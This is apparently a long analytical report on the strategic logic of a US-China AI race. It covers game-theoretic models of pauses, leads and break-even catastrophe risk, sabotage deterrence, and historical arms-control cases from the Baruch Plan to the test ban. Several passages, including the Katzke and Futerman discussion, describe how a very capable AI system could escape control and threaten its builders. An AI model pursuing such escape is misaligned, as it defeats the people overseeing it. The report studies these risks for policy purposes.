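Even if a mutual pause keeps the gap fixed, the leader has less and less time to notice and respond if the follower cheats. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7, about half as long. If a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even if it started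 on the first day, so a leader has a reason to want limits on chips as well as on models.

Gan also finds the follower reluctant. In his main example, each country expects half of the control over the world's future if both race, and both would pay for enough inspections to deter cheating until month 18.9 of the pause. If the leader expects 55 percent instead, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and both would pay for enough inspections only until month 10.8.

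The leader can make a lead-preserving deal attractive by compensating the follower. In *The IAEA Solution*, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when being ahead is very valuable, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two states. The leader would also have to judge which discoveries it could share without helping the follower catch up.

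### How close the rival is, and who knows it

In older models too, a leader has more reason to be careful when its rival is far behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. That level is subtracted from the developer's capability, and the highest score always wins. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, which is 1 when losing to a rival is as bad as disaster. At that level of enmity, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50 percent chance. Once the lead reaches 1, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

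The leader in this model uses its lead to work on safety even without a treaty, so it needs one least when its lead is large. When its lead is small, it could gain a lot from a treaty but is also more tempted to break it. In Roussel's model, the leader's threshold rises from 0.4 to 1.6 as the gap shrinks from 0.1 to zero.

The risk of disaster also depends on what the states know about each other. For two bitter enemies whose capabilities could each lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if neither knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both are public. A state that knows its rival is just behind has a specific reason to cut corners.

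More information does not always make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that the more capable state can lose. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their safety sharply when they discover they are close. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only in a highly decisive race, where a small lead makes victory very likely. In the paper's example, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 in Roussel's formula.

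Thorough inspections under a restraint deal carry a risk, because inspectors would show each government how close the other is to its own level. This information does little harm while both comply. But if the deal collapses, two states that know they are nearly level may race harder than if they had not known.

A state can also lead without knowing it. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when Washington learned that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A government that thought it was behind would have had little interest in an offer to freeze the gap.

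### Whether certainty encourages racing

Roussel and colleagues also conclude that states race more readily when they are certain superintelligence is possible. They base this on σ, and some thresholds do move as they say. If σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while the gap stays at 0.1, the follower's threshold for a mutual pause falls from 2.8 to 1.2, and the leader's threshold for stopping alone falls from 4.3 to 1.4.

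The leader's threshold for a mutual pause, however, falls only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.3. If σ instead halves to 0.05, the greater certainty makes this leader more willing to join a mutual pause but less willing to stop alone. It would join a mutual pause even if C were zero, because it already has an 88 percent chance of winning and racing would sacrifice safety for very little gain. To stop alone, it would need a C of nearly 12, because a racing follower would now probably overtake it.

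A more basic problem with the claim is that σ cannot measure whether superintelligence is possible, because one state always wins in the model. It measures how much luck determines which state gets there first. Suppose both governments thought there was a 50 percent chance that nobody could ever build superintelligence. Racing would be half as likely to bring victory and half as likely to bring catastrophe, so the threshold would stay the same. Doubt would matter only through costs that arise whether or not superintelligence is possible, such as money spent on a race or income lost to a pause.

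The claim is more convincing if it is about how reliably effort leads to success. Emery-Xu and colleagues define decisiveness as 1/σ and prove that increasing it never reduces the risk when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own. When capabilities are public, they show only that the risk is higher when decisiveness is extremely high than when it is close to zero.

The historical example for this theory is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could predict how long the work would take. It greatly increased spending, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the United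 States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have been a reason to hurry in any case.

### When leader and follower hold different beliefs

Roussel and colleagues treat C as a single objective number and leave unequal beliefs to future work. Their formula still covers a simple case, because a state's best response to a pausing rival depends on its own W and C. Suppose the leader is a convinced state that puts W at 1 and the follower is a sceptic that puts it at 0.3. With a gap of 0.1 and σ at 0.1, the leader accepts a pause that preserves its lead if it puts C at 0.4 or more, and the follower accepts if it puts C at about 0.1 or more. If the pause erases the lead, the follower accepts even if it puts C at zero, but the leader accepts only if it puts C at 2.1 or more.

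If the convinced state is behind, the lead-preserving pause becomes the difficult one to agree on, because the convinced follower needs a C of 2.8 to accept it, while the sceptical leader would accept it at any C.

The United States would be the convinced leader if its government believed what it says about the AI race. China would be the sceptical follower if its emphasis on applications reflected real doubt about AGI, and both governments would then need only moderate fear to accept a pause that preserved the American lead. But if China wants AGI and lacks only the chips, it has the strongest reason to refuse the pause that the United States would find easiest to sign. American negotiators would have to decide how much of their lead to offer to give up without knowing whether China doubts AGI or wants it.

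## How much fear of losing control it takes to change the decision

The value of AGI and the size of the lead determine how much a state gives up by accepting a limit. Whether it accepts also depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which a state values a restraint deal and continued racing equally. A government that sees a higher risk prefers the deal. Roussel and colleagues fixed the risk at 15 percent and calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state paused. One can also fix how bad a catastrophe would be and calculate how likely it would have to be.

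### Calculating the break-even risk

Suppose a state expects to win the race with probability q. Winning is worth V and losing is worth L, so a race without a catastrophe is worth, on average,

R = qV + (1 − q)L.

With probability r, the race instead ends in a loss of control that costs the state D, whoever built the system. Racing is then worth (1 − r)R − rD. If a restraint deal is worth S, the state is indifferent between the two when r equals

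r* = (R − S) / (R + D).

The numerator is what the state gives up by signing if the race would have ended well. The denominator is how much worse off the state is if the race ends in catastrophe than if it ends well.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, L is −50, D is 100 and S is 20. A state that is 80 percent sure of winning values R at 70, so its break-even risk is 50/170, or 29 percent. A state with even odds values R at 25, so its break-even risk is 4 percent. A state whose chance of winning is below about 47 percent prefers the deal even if it sees no danger.

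These odds are beliefs, so each government can think it is 80 percent likely to win, even though they can't both be right. If both think so, neither wants a deal until it sees a 29 percent risk of losing control.

The confident state's threshold falls to about 5 percent if the harm from a catastrophe, D, is 1,000 instead of 100, and to about 6 percent if the deal preserves the state's lead and so is worth 60 instead of 20. Conviction raises the threshold, to 50 percent if the state decides that AGI matters twice as much, so that V is 200 and L is −100. Even if D also doubles, the threshold is 35 percent, because the value of the deal has not grown with the value of AGI.

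A state that prefers the deal to a race may still want to cheat. If cheating would make victory certain, the state compares S with V instead of R. It then keeps the deal voluntarily only if the risk of losing control is above (V − S)/(V + D), or 40 percent. Between 29 and 40 percent, the confident state wants a deal but would break it if nobody could catch or punish it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. For a state with even odds of winning the race, this range runs from 4 to 40 percent.

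| Assumptions | Risk at which a state 80 percent sure of winning prefers the deal | Same, for a state 50 percent sure | Risk at which a state keeps the deal even if cheating ensures victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, L = −50, D = 100, S = 20 | 29% | 4% | 40% |
| Catastrophe is ten times as bad (D = 1,000) | 5% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Victory and defeat count double (V = 200, L = −100) | 50% | 20% | 60% |
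| Victory, defeat and catastrophe all count double | 35% | 12% | 45% |
| The deal preserves the state's lead (S = 60) | 6% | No lead to preserve | 20% |

Some of the people building AI give estimates in this range. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is not zero. At 10 percent, the confident state prefers a deal worth 20 once its loss from a catastrophe reaches 430, or 4.3 times the value of victory. It keeps the deal without inspections once that loss reaches 700.

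Governments act on their own officials' estimates, though, and these may be much lower. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more. A power-seeking system need not cause a catastrophe, so even a government that trusted the survey would have to guess r itself.

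### Why a frightened state wants a deal before it will stop alone

Suppose the confident state stops while its rival continues, and its chance of winning falls from 80 to 20 percent. Without a catastrophe, that outcome is worth −20 to it. If the rival's system is just as dangerous as its own, stopping does not change the risk of catastrophe. At a risk of 29 percent, where the race and the deal are each worth 20, stopping alone is worth about −44. Stopping alone is worse than racing at any risk short of certainty, because the state faces the same danger and is more likely to lose.

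Stopping alone could still make sense if it made the race safer, perhaps because a rival under less pressure would take more care. But even if withdrawing removed the danger completely, the state would prefer to withdraw only if it put the risk above 53 percent.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example with the same logic. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government that puts its own survival first will go ahead, since a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance. But if a treaty with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, the same government would hold back, even though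 it was no more afraid of its own system than before.

A state's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects its rival to do. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Her proposed pact would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

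How sure a state must be that its rival will comply depends on the stakes. At a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the confident state gets 20 if both sides keep the deal and 0 if it cheats while its rival complies. If its rival cheats, it gets −15 by racing too and −60 by stopping alone. Compared with cheating, keeping the deal gains the state 20 if the rival complies and loses it 45 if the rival cheats, so the state must be at least 69 percent sure that the rival will comply. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the state needs to be only 9 percent sure.

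Katzke and Futerman expect the low figure to be closer to the truth. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. That is true if leaders see the race as a disaster for their own country, but a government that considers catastrophe only about as bad as victory is good would want much better inspections.

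### When the deal removes only part of the danger

So far the deal has removed the danger entirely. In practice, a third country might keep going, or a signatory might run a secret project. If a fraction k of the risk remains, the break-even risk becomes

r* = (R − S) / [(R + D) − k(S + D)].

For the confident state, a deal that removes half the risk raises the threshold from 29 to 45 percent. If a deal removed the same share of the risk as Gan's 24-month mutual pause, which cuts it from 80 to 7 percent, the threshold would be 31 percent. In Gan's less hopeful case, the pause cuts the risk only to 79 percent and the threshold would be 97 percent, so even a very frightened government could reasonably refuse such a deal.

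A temporary pause is different, because both states can resume the race afterwards. Its value depends on what researchers achieve during it. Tan assumes that the chance of building AGI safely rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the risk halves every 18 months, a six-month pause removes about a fifth of it and a three-year pause removes three quarters. If the confident state puts the risk at 10 percent and keeps its lead, it gains 3.5 from the short pause and nearly 13 from the long one, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

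A government far below the 29 percent threshold could therefore accept a pause or pacing, though not a permanent ceiling, but only if it expected the time to be useful. If its engineers say that they can learn to control the next generation of models only by building it, a pause has a downside but no safety benefit.

### Fear that makes a state race harder

A government will agree to a deal limiting AI development out of fear only if it believes that its own systems are dangerous and that delay would make them safer. It also has to believe that its rival shares the fear or will be bound by the deal. A government can be very afraid of AI without believing all of this, and it may then try to win quickly, hold its rival back, or threaten it with sabotage.

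Leaders who fear only the rival's systems have a reason to build their own first. Tan calls the extra gain from being the safer winner the "saviour premium". In the earlier example, a state put its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 60, which made the premium 40. Building AGI cost only 10, so the state would deploy it even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan says that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified taking part in the race with arguments of this kind.

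Both states can sincerely reason this way at once. At least one is wrong about having the safer system, but neither can easily find out which, because a state that wants to keep its lead has little reason to show its rival how it controls its models.

Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that falls short of catastrophe, would lead governments to cooperate, as some people expect. An accident may convince both states that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but it doesn't change whether it is better to deploy first or second. If each state trusts itself more than its rival, the accident makes both hurry.

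An accident may still raise r above the break-even threshold for a deal. This is more likely if the accident happens in a government's own country. A failure in a Chinese laboratory might only strengthen Washington's belief that China should not win, whereas the incidents of July 2026 involved American models.

A government can also respond to danger by slowing its rival. It stays free to develop its own AI, so the rival sees no difference between a safety measure and an attack on its economy. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes this problem between Washington and Beijing. Amodei had written an essay calling for slower AI development and saying that pacing it worldwide would require cooperation with China. In the same essay, he said the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping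 its restrictions on advanced chips.

China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump has warned that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Americans often view China itself as the AI safety threat. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. If Washington fears Chinese AI and Beijing fears American containment, both governments can describe AI as dangerous without wanting to limit their own.

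Governments could start with something more modest than a restraint deal. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi Jinping need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. Thorbecke wants each side to see what the other fears and how it is managing those risks, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for reckless acceleration. If one government learned that the other feared its own AI systems, it would have more reason to believe the other would keep a restraint deal.

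### Threats of sabotage

Fear of a rival's project can also lead a state to threaten it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a motive whether or not the project stays under control, since the state could use superintelligence to dominate them or lose control of it and destroy them. They can therefore make the threat even if they trust their own engineers to keep AI under control.

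A credible threat of sabotage would make a state more willing to accept a deal. Suppose rivals could stop the confident state's project half the time and leave it with nothing. Racing would then be worth half as much, and the state's break-even risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent. If sabotage worked more than 71 percent of the time, the state would prefer the deal even if it had no fear of losing control of its own systems.

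Rendall and colleagues doubt that states could rely on such threats. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme, and the two countries that lead in AI have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to risk war over a project that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. So the threat may become credible only late in the race, when a leader that expects to win within weeks may speed up instead of stopping.

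Secret cyberattacks could also lead both sides to think they could win a war, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should oppose a race. As they describe it, that case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to survive. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

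Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability. The new system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. But a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the project first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons for a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, and hope the war stayed small.

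Katzke and Futerman see three ways the leader could avoid this, each with a problem. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The leader might keep the project secret, but the buildings, electricity and researchers it would need make that unlikely. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Better security also gives a rival that can't steal the leader's work more reason to attack it.

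The same assumptions make loss of control worse and more likely. If it escaped control, a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. And if capabilities rose fast enough to surpass every other army and AI system, control methods that worked on one model might fail on a far more capable one before researchers could replace them. A race would increase the danger by moving money and staff from safety research to building more capable systems.

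Even a successful project could endanger the country that ran it. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the country's own citizens as well as foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think this undermines the common American argument that the United States must race to defend liberal democracy against a Chinese victory.

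They conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They claim that the United States and China would both prefer not to develop superintelligence if there were a "non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or political breakdown. In the break-even calculation, however, the confident state needs a 29 percent risk before it prefers the deal, so a 10 percent risk would not be enough, even though it is not negligible.

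The difference comes mainly from what each state wants. Katzke and Futerman assume that states race for security, not expansion. Such a state values victory no more than the present balance of power, so V and S are both 20, and it may consider defeat as bad as extinction, so L is −100. Even with an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth −4 before counting any risk of catastrophe, so the state prefers the deal. It also gains nothing by cheating, because even certain victory is worth no more than the deal, and any risk makes cheating worse. But a government that hopes to use AGI to dominate others, or to become much richer, has a reason to race that their argument doesn't cover.

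They are also right that a belief in decisive advantage implies severe consequences if control fails, but that belief doesn't establish how likely failure is, and they take no position on the probability. A government could accept that very rapid progress makes control harder and still trust its engineers to manage it, perhaps because earlier models had behaved well. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have.

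Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspections. Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell a military technology from its civilian uses and the rest of the economy does not depend on it. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet be using its product. But companies now build frontier models to sell, so a limit on training would affect their businesses. Inspectors would also have to tell a forbidden training run from the development of an ordinary commercial product.

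### Why other models reach different conclusions

Tan's "suicide region", first published in December 2025, gives the opposite result from Katzke and Futerman's. With a building cost of 10, an 80 percent chance that AGI is safe and a loss of 200 from catastrophe, the region covers any value of AGI between 12.5 and 62.5. A state that deploys first expects a loss if AGI is worth less than 62.5, but it still deploys if AGI is worth more than 12.5 and it thinks its rival will otherwise deploy. If the loss from catastrophe doubles, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays the same.

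Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a first strike can avoid disaster by waiting, so a more destructive war makes it more cautious. With the same numbers, it would strike only if the prize were worth more than 62.5, or more than 112.5 if war did twice as much damage. In the AGI race, waiting leaves the disaster just as likely.

A penalty that falls only on the deploying state would have a different effect. Tan suggests that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they release an AGI without independent safety certification. In the example, adding a penalty of 100 to the shared loss if the system proves unsafe would raise the lower limit from 12.5 to 37.5. To make the state as cautious as a planner who cared about both sides, the penalty would have to be 400, twice what each side loses in a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could post enough to cover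 global ruin, and no court could easily collect it from a great power.

Tan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than it seems. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government goes ahead at a 10 percent risk because it expects China to go ahead if it doesn't, as a state in Tan's model would. They then add an option that Tan's model leaves out, a treaty that could restrain China too. Two governments can choose between a race and a treaty while AGI is still years away, but once it is only weeks away, they may have time only to choose who goes first.

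Wonder weapons, the possibility of a preemptive strike and repeated play all make Root's sabotage game more unstable. But cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could make cooperation possible.

Accumulating risk could change the decision even if each step looked acceptable. Suppose every new generation of models brings a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. A confident state with a threshold of 29 percent would accept that risk each time, but over 12 generations the cumulative risk is about 31 percent. The state might refuse a deal if it considered only the next model, but sign if it considered the whole series. Mutual restraint would reduce the cumulative risk by preventing later generations from being built. Tan's model includes only one decision to deploy, so it leaves out this reason for restraint.

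Inspections also have different effects early and late in the race. Tan finds that while a rival is far from AGI, reliable monitoring shows the leader that it has time to be careful. Near the end, the same monitoring may show the follower that it is about to lose, and the follower may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Governments therefore have the best chance of restraining each other early, when they have the least evidence that they could lose control.

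## When leading states accepted or refused limits on weapons

Between 1946 and 1986 the United States decided at least six times whether to limit a weapon in which it led the Soviet Union or hoped to lead. It turned down limits on the hydrogen bomb, on missiles with several warheads and on defences in space. It accepted a limit on nuclear testing and gave up biological weapons. In 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb, it offered to give the bomb up, but only as the last step of a long process. These decisions can be compared by how far ahead officials thought they were, how decisive they thought the weapon was, what they feared, and whether the limit would have kept their lead.

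### Giving up the atomic bomb last

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, suggested in July 1945 that Washington look for ways to use its head start on the bomb to bring about political change in the Soviet Union. Within two months he thought this was dangerous. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* warned of a secret arms race "of a rather desperate character". He guessed that the Soviet Union would need four to 20 years to build a bomb, and thought the exact figure mattered less than whether the country would be a cooperative partner by then.

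The American plan for international control of atomic energy grew out of the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946). An international authority would own and run every dangerous facility in the world, from uranium mines to the plants that made nuclear fuel. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. He told the delegates in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction, and that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon.

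Baruch's terms, which the Australian foreign minister passed on in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, required governments first to agree on a system of control, put it into operation and fix the punishments for breaking it. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how only after that. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to the control authority while the Americans kept their monopoly.

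Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. According to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Gordon Arneson, an American official who had spent two years at the talks, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the proposal included no inspections, and he thought no grown man should have taken it seriously. Gromyko's version would have ended the American lead at once and left the Soviet Union able to continue in secret, while Baruch's would have kept the lead until the Americans were satisfied that nobody could cheat.

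The order of the stages had critics in Washington too. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote to Truman in July 1946 that he was troubled by a growing belief that the country should arm itself "to the teeth" (History Matters, 1946). He later argued with Baruch's staff about the stages and apparently wanted some concession to Soviet distrust. Arneson, in an interview for the Truman Library, called the quarrel a tempest in a teapot.

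A better sequence might not have helped. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials did not know how far the programme had progressed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, and Arneson at first assumed that a country so far behind would welcome an agreement that made everyone equal. But a follower that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to accept limits that preserve the leader's advantage. Soviet leaders also feared that inspectors would discover how weak their economy was.

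Nobody found out whether the United States would have carried out the last stage. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman took comfort in a vote of ten to nothing for the American proposal, with two abstentions, but without Soviet consent the vote did not bind Washington. Arneson conceded that the Americans would also have had difficulties with the plan. The American monopoly was also weaker than it looked. A member of the new Atomic Energy Commission who visited Los Alamos in 1946 found no weapon ready for use.

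### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks, officials in Washington were arguing over whether to build a "super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to ignite a far larger one. The question went to the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. It put the chance of success within five years at better than even, though the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build the weapon and explode it. Once a design worked, anyone could make the bomb bigger by adding cheap fuel.

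No member of the committee supported an all-out effort. Six of the eight present wanted an unqualified promise never to build the weapon. They feared that the radioactivity from a few large bombs could have global effects, and that a bomb with no limit on its power might become a weapon of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

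The committee also thought the United States could do without the hydrogen bomb. The majority wrote that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the same report, the committee recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Oppenheimer's committee was therefore proposing a limit that ruled out the hydrogen bomb but left the United States free to develop the kinds of weapons in which it already led.

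The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb at that time. Their memorandum to the president, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), reported that as few as ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. A ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft, which might make the United States more vulnerable than Russia. The commissioners also doubted that hydrogen bombs would greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. But they thought the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States could. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee, however, said it was by no means certain that the Russians would succeed within a decade.

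On both bodies, those who wanted to renounce the weapon thought it added little to American strength. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, believed Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their military problems. Henry Smyth, another commissioner, doubted that the weapon offered a military advantage even if the Russians had it, and pointed out that a decision to hold back is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean, who thought the bomb might be decisive in a war, would not give it up unless Moscow agreed to controls. He said that announcing American restraint could give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

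The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) agreed with Dean about the danger of a Soviet monopoly, writing that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They added that American restraint would not stop others from building it, and that military considerations decisively outweighed the moral objections. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, listened to Oppenheimer for an hour and a half and was not persuaded. According to Arneson, he asked how anyone could expect "a paranoid adversary to disarm by example".

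When Truman met his advisers about the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, he asked them one question, "Can the Russians do this?" They all said yes, and he told them to go ahead. Arneson recalled that Truman cut Lilienthal short, and suspected that the president had decided long before. In public, Truman promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

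Fear of the weapon is a poor reason for one state to give it up if its rival will build it anyway, but Truman could have sought an agreement with the Soviet government. Fermi and Rabi proposed a joint pledge, and Dean and his fellow commissioner Lewis Strauss proposed a secret approach to Moscow before any decision to proceed. Truman's government tried neither. Arneson thought that after years of Soviet refusals at the United Nations, an agreement was impossible. He may have been right, but a pledge that outsiders could check by watching for explosions would not have required the inspectors whom Stalin had refused to admit.

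The advisers also recommended working towards a test and postponing any decision on producing and stockpiling the weapon until the results were in. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered the same day, quotes their question about whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. By early March Truman had issued a secret order for an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

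The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, judged that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right and that the United States could have waited for signs of a Soviet bomb and still caught up in time. York knew the test dates, but Truman had to decide without them in 1950, just after the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb much sooner than Groves had predicted.

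### Weapons that only one side could build

By the late 1960s the United States had a clear lead in MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can aim each at a different target. It flight-tested them in 1968 and put them into service in 1970. The Soviet Union did not flight-test its own until 1973. The two countries were negotiating the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements, SALT I, for most of that time, so they had a chance to ban MIRVs while only one of them had any.

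In April 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed limits on MIRVs that suited its own position. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. American engineers had already done many of their tests, so the ban would have kept the Soviet Union from gaining the same knowledge. The Soviet negotiators proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have stopped the American programme and let theirs catch up. Neither government moved far from its offer.

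The agreements of May 1972 restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, which American officials could accept partly because their missiles carried more warheads. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John Maurer argues that the Nixon administration deliberately used SALT to slow the Soviet build-up in numbers while protecting the American advantage in technology.

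Verification was also a problem, since satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads each missile carried. A ban on flight tests would have been easier to check from a distance, though, and would have been most useful before either side had finished testing. The administration seems to have overestimated how long its lead would last. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the biggest type. By the end of the 1970s, American officials feared that those warheads could destroy American missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had run the SALT policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully.

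At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, US President Ronald Reagan refused to limit a missile defense system that did not yet exist. He had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) three years earlier, hoping to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to halve their strategic weapons within five years, and discussed abolishing ballistic missiles altogether within ten. But Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal.

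Reagan offered to share the finished defences, which in principle would have removed the Soviet fear of being left behind. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. The exchange shows that a promise to share future gains is hard to believe when the two sides trade so little now. Tan's proposal to share the value of AGI would meet the same disbelief.

SDI never produced the shield. In 1987, a panel of the American Physical Society reported that it would take at least another decade of intensive research to find out whether beam weapons would work. The government had spent about $30 billion by 1993, when the Clinton administration narrowed and renamed the programme. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even with AGI, a missile shield might not protect a country, because an attacker could smuggle bombs in by sea instead.

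Gorbachev also seems to have overestimated what SDI could do, since he passed up large cuts to American forces to try to stop it. In February 1987 he stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed one that December. Both sides' belief in a decisive weapon had held up the deal, for opposite reasons, and negotiations became easier once the Soviet side lost interest in SDI.

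### The limits that the United States accepted

Nuclear testing harmed the countries that did it. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. In a televised speech on the Partial Test Ban in July 1963, President Kennedy spoke of children with cancer in their bones and said that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left the United States and the Soviet Union free to test underground.

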